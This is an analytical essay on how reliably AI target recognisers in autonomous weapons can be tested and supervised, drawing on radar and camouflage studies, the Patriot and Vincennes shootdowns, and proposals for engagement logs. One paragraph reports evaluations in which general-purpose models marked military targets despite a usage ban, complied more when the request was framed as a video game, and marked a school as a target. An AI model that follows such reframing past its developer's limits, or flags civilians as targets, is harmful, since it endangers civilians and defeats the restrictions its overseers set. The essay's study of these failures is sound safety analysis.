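*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much a change of scene can affect vehicle recognition in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather. A neural network learned to identify 40 models of civilian vehicle from 19,584 images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It identified the correct model in 96.8% of other images from those two scenes, but in 22.8% of 77,791 images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland. Random guessing would have scored 2.5%. The network's scores are averages over three training runs, which differed little.

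To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the backgrounds alone. It still named the right model in 75.6% of images from the original scenes, but in only 6.9% from the new ones. Much of what the network had learned was which patch of ground went with which vehicle. When it saw only the vehicles, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background explains part of the fall in accuracy but not most of it. Naming one of 40 models is harder than separating military trucks from civilian ones, so a weapon's recogniser might lose much less. But testers who stayed in the original scenes would have seen 96.8% accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem.

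Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. In a separate experiment with less training data, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya then gave the network images from the new angle for 30 of the 40 vehicles. At a gap of 45 degrees, its accuracy on the other ten fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and it misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 vehicles it had seen from that angle. If a weapon's library held images of enemy launchers from every angle but of local lorries from only a few, the same effect could make it label lorries as launchers.

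Since a radar's viewing angle is always known, Shaya suggests referring the image to an analyst whenever the gap is large. A munition without a data link could only hold fire in that case.

People may also misjudge which conditions are difficult for recognition software. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey marks that imitated obstacles and weather. One model scored 81.0% on clear images. With about 80% of the picture covered, its score fell by 21.6 percentage points when the marks were wide vertical bars and by 60.2 when they were thin streaks of simulated rain. The researchers ran each test once and used drawn marks instead of real rain, so the exact numbers don't predict performance in bad weather. But the results show that the amount of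 a vehicle left visible can be a poor guide to how well software will recognise it.

### Deception, updates and interactions

An enemy will try to create conditions that the testers did not foresee. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its score for locating and naming vehicles, out of 100, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which alters the surface texture. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see, and the detector's main difficulty was telling the types apart.

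The researchers then used an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to some training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. Most of the gain came on foliage and netting. The editor could not imitate multispectral camouflage well, and the score for it dropped from 75.4 to 70.9, though with three training runs that could be chance. Developers can prepare a weapon for a type of camouflage they know about, but this may not help it with other types. The test included only military vehicles, so it did not measure how often camouflage leads to attacks on civilians.

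Camouflage can raise the civilian share of strikes even if it doesn't change how the recogniser treats civilian vehicles. If the enemy hid the 20 trucks well enough to cut the detection rate from 95% to 50%, the recogniser would flag ten of them and the same 9.8 civilian vehicles, so about half the flags would be wrong. Enemies can also target the recognition software directly. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns that blend in with the surroundings and make drone cameras detect the wearer less often. Its developers tested the patterns against eight detectors.

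Changes to the software after testing are another source of error. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the last layer of one model on their military photographs, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Their robustness score for simulated snow, which is average accuracy across all amounts of snow divided by accuracy on clear images, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying each robustness score by the corresponding accuracy on clear images gives the average accuracy in snow, which rose only from about 30% to about 32%. An army that expected the 32-point gain on clear images to carry over to snow would have greatly overestimated the updated model's accuracy there.

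General-purpose models sold to the public change more abruptly. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reported in November 2026 that the evaluation firm Vals AI had shown several of them satellite images and drone scenes and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, marked at least one target in 6% of responses to the satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The results also varied with the wording of the request. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 complied in 36% of responses to a plain request and in 82% when the researchers said the exercise was a video game.

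Those percentages measure willingness, but the firm also found serious errors. In real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, Opus 5.5 marked a school next to a military compound as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic forbids this use. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, its spokesperson told reporters that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The tests reveal little about purpose-built recognisers, but they are a strong reason not to assume that a new version of a model will behave like the old one.

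Armies can avoid unplanned changes by freezing a weapon's software before issuing it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may become more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall, as IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* points out.

Systems working together can also fail in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Going idle is a fairly safe failure, but munitions that share a recogniser would also share its mistakes. If one mistook a certain lorry for a launcher, the others probably would too. Over many attacks, the average number of wrong strikes might be the same as if the errors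 were independent, but they would be concentrated in a few very bad attacks.

The enemy's systems and soldiers are also part of the interaction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Its developers could test how it reacts to gunfire, but not how the other side would respond to being shot at.

### What trials can show

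Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials when none of them fail, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

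Public demonstrations provide far less evidence than this. In January 2026 a small Swedish drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people had set the limits of the mission and kept a pilot on standby. The flight showed that a small drone can do this, but one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

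Measuring the rare errors that matter most to civilians takes many test cases. To show that a recogniser wrongly flags no more than one civilian vehicle in 4,900, the rate required for the first area in the example, testers would have to run it on about 14,700 civilian vehicles without a single wrong flag.

Those vehicles would also have to be independent of one another. Three hundred frames of one van driving past a camera are closer to one trial than to 300. Shaya makes a similar point about radar images of a vehicle from neighbouring angles, which are almost duplicates. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the network is tested partly on near-copies of its training images. The same problem arises if engineers correct the software after each failure and then repeat the trials on the same range, because the corrections fit the software to that range.

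Trials are evidence only about the conditions sampled. To establish the 1% limit separately for each combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and day or night, testers would need 24 sets of 300 trials, or 7,200 in all, even before accounting for what the enemy might do. An error rate that is low on average can also be very high in one place. Suppose the recogniser always flags one old model of farm lorry as a target, and that model makes up one in 1,000 of the vehicles available for testing. A random sample of 300 vehicles has about a 74% chance of not including it. In a valley where most farmers drive that model, the weapon would attack most of their lorries.

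Soldiers can look out only for the errors that trials have revealed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people. If this error had never appeared in a test, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

### Whether limits can replace knowledge of the weapon

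Some researchers conclude, or nearly conclude, that nobody can predict learned systems well enough to use them lawfully as autonomous weapons. In a UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous systems (2021), Holland Michel argues that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. He calls these failures "known unknowns". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot solve the problem, because testers cannot measure what they do not know to measure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues more narrowly that generative AI cannot handle the novel situations that war produces.

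A test may leave out local knowledge. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5*, an autonomous weapon fires on a house that it identifies as a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought on that street would have known that glare from a glass building made the house a bad position for a sniper, but nobody had programmed the weapon to consider this. If the system had only given advice, one of those soldiers might have stopped the attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns about opaque systems that can engage targets by themselves because they leave people no later chance to catch an odd result.

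Commanders arguably do not have to foresee every failure if they can limit the harm any failure could do. If a system is used only in an area without civilians, most recognition errors will not harm civilians, whatever causes them. Such limits also make recognition easier because, as Chatham House notes, autonomous systems work best where there is little uncertainty about their surroundings. Testing can also help even if it is incomplete. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) says that unpredictability may be inherent in large language models, but that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

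The strength of the reply depends on which limit the commander relies on. The smaller area in the example has 20 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. Suppose ten of the civilian vehicles are a local lorry that was missing from the training data. If the recogniser flags those ten as often as it flags military trucks, it will produce about 9.6 wrong flags and 19 correct ones. Civilian vehicles then make up 34% of the flags, the same share as in the area with 980 civilian vehicles, so the forecast of 1% depended on the trial results. Whatever the recogniser does, the munitions cannot hit more than 20 civilian vehicles if there are only 20, and three munitions cannot engage more than three. Commanders can justify these two claims without understanding the recogniser, but the claims don't cover how many people are in each vehicle or nearby.

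Confining a weapon to a small area does little good if the area is full of civilians. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that its operators sent it towards the station and its software then selected the object to attack, most likely propane tanks. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that it missed and exploded nearby. The software may well have recognised the tanks correctly. But anyone who sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city could foresee that people would be close to whatever it hit, however well its software recognised objects.

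The case for bounded use is therefore strongest at sea, in empty desert and along parts of a front line where someone has checked that civilians have left. In a town the sceptics have the better argument, because a commander there would have to rely on the false-flag rate for local vehicles and people, which is the number most likely to change with the surroundings. Searching a large, populated area for hidden launchers is one of the main reasons to want a loitering munition, but limits on area, time and number help least with that task.

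The limits can also fail. A timer or a magazine with three munitions is simple enough to trust, but a boundary on a map works only if the weapon can determine its position. Ukrainian soldiers found that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside. Russia's V2U works around jamming by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it relies on image matching to locate itself as well as to recognise targets. Snow or fresh shell damage could therefore make it worse both at recognising targets and at staying inside the area where its mistakes would do no harm.

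## Do operators form accurate expectations in practice?

Even if testers have measured a weapon's errors carefully, operators act on their own expectations of what it will do. Psychologists call these expectations a mental model, meaning the operator's picture of how a system will behave and respond to commands. The model need not include the system's inner workings, but it has to cover unusual conditions, where it matters most. A driver, for example, needs to expect a car to slide on ice.

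Operators form their first mental model of a weapon in training and update it through the interface, meaning the displays and controls. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study (Puscas, 2022), notes that operators far from a weapon can sense what it is doing only through the interface. Experience corrects the mental model only if operators see the system go wrong. A crew that has watched it handle a thousand easy cases has good reason to trust it in similar cases, but may come to trust it in all cases.

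Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine. People who have it monitor the system poorly and tend to do what it recommends. The opposite error is to overrule a system that is right. Puscas expects AI to make both errors worse. She also thinks operators of systems that keep learning will need extra training, because an accurate mental model may become inaccurate as the system changes.

### The Tornado

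During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft. These shootdowns show how operators can form wrong expectations. Patriot classified objects using rules programmed by engineers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a coded signal, but received no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

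The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains the symbol. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

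The Patriot crew took the Tornado's failure to answer IFF signals as a sign that it was hostile, but the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. That mode might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, but the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

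The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working largely alone, not that the weapon was selecting its own targets. The inquiry thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

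According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different starting points.

If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Although the crew were fully trained by the Army's standards, they had little reason to expect that the system might soon reclassify an object it displayed as an incoming missile.

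### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look at each target before the system could fire. The software stayed in automatic mode, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the next shootdown happened under this arrangement.

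On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, found one of the F/A-18s and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

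US Central Command, which ran the war, instead blamed operators at two batteries and the command centre for mistaking the aircraft itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The first battery reported a missile, and the command centre designated the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

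The accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire, but both involve a mistaken expectation. In Hawley's version, the director misjudged what a command would do. In Central Command's version, the operators gave too much weight to agreement between sources that could easily share an error. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre relied partly on their reports.

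For the same reason, a second operator adds less protection than one might expect. Each Patriot battery had two operators to confirm targets, and a vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said that both had exactly the same display in battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The second operator may notice a symbol that the first overlooked, but if the system displays the wrong symbol, both operators see the same error.

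### Why the crews trusted Patriot

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared this with some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. An error that rare would be hard to notice in ordinary use, but because there were so few real targets, it accounted for 18% of the engagements.

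The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the mismatch to the automatic mode's design, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is more varied and harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

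The Army changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley thinks the mode's apparent success made the Army complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

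Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not cover this. An Army board of inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

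The Patriot crews had learned much of their automation bias from the Army. Hawley says they did what their training and their commanders encouraged. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that in May 2004 Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley writes, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, and Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted.

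Even good training may not make someone a reliable supervisor. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens for hours, and someone who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation before they can usefully intervene. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the console.

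### What changed after 2003

The most drastic change came straight after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, but Iraq also sent no more ballistic missiles for it to engage, so this doesn't show that the rule would have worked under attack. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain approval, and Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

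In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had improved Patriot through changes to hardware, software and tactics. It also tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, so that decisions to fire would no longer rest mainly with two people in a van. Trainers began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to query the system about its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong.

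Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in a test of new Patriot software. The crews had completed their training events for the test but had not reached the required standard. Ten years later he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still left these jobs before they were truly proficient. We can therefore learn more from his evidence about the effects of modest reforms than about what thorough training could achieve.

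### Experiments on predicting and trusting machines

Inquiries mostly examine engagements that went wrong, so they cannot show how often people misjudge a system. Experiments can measure this, although most use civilians and tasks in which nobody is in danger.

One way to test people's mental model of a system is to ask them to predict its output before they see it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this test to compare five kinds of explanation for models that classified text and tabular data. The five included LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the result, and prototypes, which are typical examples for comparison. They found clear evidence that explanations improved predictions in very few cases. LIME helped people predict results from tabular data, and prototypes helped them predict how a changed input would alter the output.

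Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped. Asking operators whether they like a display is therefore a poor way for a weapon's designers to find out whether operators understand the system. Hawley similarly criticizes Army tests that relied on questionnaires, because operators new to a system may not know what they are missing.

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using models that predicted apartment prices in experiments with about 3,800 participants. The models all gave the same predictions, but they differed in how many features they used and whether participants could see the formula. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's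 output. However, people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Newer work has extended these tests to language models such as *Proto-lm* (2023), which explains its output with similar examples. People who saw these examples could reproduce more of its decisions than people in a random baseline condition. A random baseline is fairly easy to beat, and the tasks involved short texts, so the result offers little guidance on what an operator could do with sensor images in combat.

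Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied trust in automated identification more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some conditions with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Because the participants were members of the public, the study cannot show how trained soldiers would behave. But it suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make some operators too trusting, and that an army should measure how its training affects trust instead of assuming that any training helps.

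### What a display can show

An interface can correct an operator's mental model of an autonomous weapon during an operation if it shows the right information. Designers have several obvious options for what to display, but each can also mislead the operator.

A confidence score measures how strongly an object matches the target profile. If a screen shows 95%, an operator will probably read it as a 95% chance that the object is a military target. That reading is correct only if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions. In the earlier example of an area full of civilian vehicles, the recogniser detected 95% of military trucks, but about a third of its flags were wrong. An operator who mistook that detection rate for the chance that a flag was right would expect only one flag in 20 to be wrong.

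The display can also show the current target profile. Close-in ship defences such as Phalanx let operators set limits on the speed of the objects they engage, and Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that these weapons will also destroy friendly objects that match the criteria. An operator who sees the actual limits on the screen can consider what else might meet them. A label such as "anti-radiation missile" is quicker to read but doesn't show how broad the criteria are. If the system learned the profile from data, designers may have only a label and sample pictures to show. An operator who sees pictures of launchers will assume that the system responds to the launchers, when it may be responding partly to the ground behind them.

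Operators also need to know what their own commands will do. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, a warning that ready status would trigger an immediate launch could have corrected the director's mistake. A display that showed only each launcher's status, "standby" or "ready", would not have corrected it.

If a loitering munition has a data link, its operator might see a map of the area it has yet to search. The map depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which jamming can corrupt. It also goes out of date if the link fails. A munition flying at 120 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres from its last reported position after five minutes. And even an accurate map won't show whether a convoy of refugees has entered the unsearched area since launch.

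Outdated or missing information contributed to a more recent shootdown. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets in the Red Sea after misidentifying the first as a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The first jet's crew ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Humans decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but their information about the aircraft came from a highly automated combat system.

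The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had repeatedly failed, sometimes by displaying outdated information. The sailors on duty did not know it was not working. They could not tell whether an aircraft had failed to identify itself or their own equipment had failed to receive its reply. Data links to other units were also unreliable. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

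Poor preparation made these faults more dangerous. Investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training as well as failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's air mission. Investigators still faulted the captain's decision to fire, because he could have understood and reduced many of these problems beforehand.

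### Whether operators need explanations in combat

A sceptic could argue that operators in combat need training and clear limits rather than explanations. They may have a minute or less to decide, and the experiments give little reason to expect most explanations to help in that time. Similarly, Puscas argues that dashboards showing part of an AI system's reasoning can make the system easier to understand, but that they also complicate the operator's task and can weaken human control.

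The Patriot cases support the argument for limits, especially limits that work without the operator's judgement. Tighter classification criteria might have prevented the Tornado engagement whatever the crew believed. Standby mode was less dependable because it protected aircraft only if the people using it understood what would happen when they ended it. The ban on firing without approval did not depend on that understanding, but it could have left troops undefended against a missile attack.

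The record on training is more mixed. Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the system when they should have questioned it. Hawley wants longer training built around difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust a system and when to look more closely. He thinks operators must also understand how a system's algorithms determine what it does. Soldiers can study this kind of explanation for weeks in a classroom or simulator instead of reading it off a screen during an attack.

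Some information still has to reach operators in combat. Gettysburg's crew could not have learned from training that their IFF system had failed that night, so they needed a plain warning. The Patriot crew would have benefited from knowing that a descending aircraft also fitted the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Under pressure, a short message that gives operators a specific reason to doubt the system is more useful than a full account of its reasoning.

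The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed explanations during an engagement than against explanations in training or warnings about faults. It also applies only when an operator can still intervene, which is impossible after the launch of a munition without a data link.

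## What must be recorded to reconstruct an engagement?

Crew members' honest accounts of an engagement can be badly wrong, so investigators need data recorded at the time. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous, but the ship's Aegis air defence system recorded radar tracks, identification signals and many of the operators' actions on magnetic tape.

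The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the memories of the ship's crew with the tapes. After the shootdown, the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. On the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until a missile hit it at 13,500 feet, when it was flying at 383 knots. Several crew members remembered it thousands of feet lower when the ship fired. The inquiry traced one of these memories to a genuine reading of 7,800 feet, taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell towards the sea.

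The tapes also suggested why the crew mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator had received an identification code that Iranian F-14s used, although the airliner transmitted only a civilian code. Investigators reconstructed which buttons he had pressed and found that he had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. For almost 90 seconds, his equipment kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. The code may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

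The tapes did not show why the crew thought the airliner was descending. The inquiry suggested that, under stress, an operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's history office, offers another explanation. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match another ship's label. It later gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

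*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines the same possibility. The inquiry had ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, which is a different error from reusing the airliner's old number. The inquiry's timeline even shows an operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. However, the inquiry relied largely on crew members' memories of what they told one another over the ship's internal circuits. With a recording of those conversations, investigators could have tested Cox's explanation.

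### What a log should contain

According to the United Nations transcript, Utrecht University proposed in September 2026 that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how autonomous weapons functioned, but it did not specify what the logs should contain. If a loitering munition sent to find missile launchers hit a bus, an investigator would need nine kinds of record to reconstruct the engagement fully.

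| Layer | What it contains | What an investigator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Exact identifiers of the program, trained model and calibration files | Was this the version that testers and legal reviewers had approved? |
| Mission settings | Target profile, search area, time limit and maximum number of engagements | Was the bus inside the area, and did the settings allow the strike? |
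| Sensor inputs | Camera images, other sensor readings and position data | What could the munition detect? |
| Internal scores | Objects detected, labels, scores and thresholds | How narrowly did the bus qualify as a target, and what were the alternatives? |
| Selected target | The chosen object, its position, the aim point and the time | Did the munition choose the bus, or aim at something else and miss? |
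| Human commands | Activation, approvals, changes and attempts to abort, with the identity of each person | Who launched it, and did anyone try to stop it? |
| Operator's screen | The images, labels and warnings on display | What could the operator have known? |
| Communications | Messages sent and received, and interruptions to the link | Did an order to abort reach the munition? |
| Observed effects | Footage of the impact and later reports from the site | What did it hit, and whom did it harm? |

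The internal scores need to cover the objects the munition rejected as well as the one it attacked. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) calls for high-fidelity recordings of input data, the alternatives a system considered and the actions it selected. If the munition scored the bus at 0.83 and a real launcher nearby at 0.40, investigators would have a recognition problem to examine. If it never detected the launcher, they might look first at the camera or the search route. Even with these scores, investigators may see a machine learning system's inputs and outputs without learning how it got from one to the other, as Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* warns.

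What the operator's screen showed must be recorded separately, because a computer can hold information that its operator never sees. The Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, but the large display in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, though smaller screens nearby could. Investigators were unable to extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

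A version number on a label is weak evidence if the software can change without anyone updating the label. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the exact state of each military system's model and tying its weapons review to that state. The next check would then reveal an unauthorised learning update, and the system could lose its permission to operate. However, a munition might change after one check and attack before the next, so the launcher could automatically identify and record the installed model just before each launch.

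Designers can't anticipate everything an investigator will want to know. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) therefore recommends logs that are standardised but extendable, so that engineers can add new kinds of entry later without rewriting the main software. For example, if an investigation into a strike on a bus fails because nobody recorded the camera's exposure setting, engineers could start recording it before the next mission.

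### Running the decision again

If the log includes the munition's inputs, investigators can attempt a replay, running the same software on those inputs to reproduce the decision. They can then check whether the software really gives the bus a score of 0.83 and inspect intermediate calculations that were too large to log.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of automated vehicles, cites guidance from the US road safety regulator that vehicles should record everything relevant to an event and to the system's performance. The study takes this to mean that the log should ideally contain enough information to restore the system's full state and replay the event. Replaying a weapon's engagement faithfully has four main requirements.

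A replay needs the exact inputs the software received, in their original order and with their original timing. Besides camera images, these may include position estimates, temperature readings and messages from other drones. If the munition's processor was busy and skipped a frame, the replay has to skip the same frame. If the software combines scores over several frames, the replay also has to restore the software's memory to its state when the recording started.

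Investigators need the same trained model the weapon used, along with the code that crops and adjusts each image before the model receives it. An army can archive one copy of each version instead of storing a copy in every log. If the system learns in the field, the army would have to save the model as it was at the time of the engagement.

Some programs use random numbers, for example to vary a search route. A computer usually generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed produces the same sequence again, so it must be recorded to reconstruct the engagement.

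**The same numerical environment.** To recompute a recogniser's score, investigators need the same type of chip and the same supporting software, or settings that force a fixed order of calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, in a common number format with about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because the format can't store all nine digits of 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips that split a large sum among many processing units may add the parts in a different order on different runs. The effect on the score is usually tiny, but it can matter if the score is very close to the threshold.

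Investigators can check a replay against the recorded scores. If thousands of replayed scores match those in the log, that is good evidence that the images, model and log belong together. If the scores differ, investigators may have the wrong version of the model, altered images or a different kind of processor from the one in the weapon. They need to find the cause before drawing conclusions from the replay.

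A replay also can't show how the surroundings would have responded to a different decision. If the replayed software turns left where the munition turned right, the recorded images no longer match what the munition's camera would have captured. From that point, investigators need a simulation, which is only as reliable as its model of the surroundings.

### How much data a weapon can keep or send

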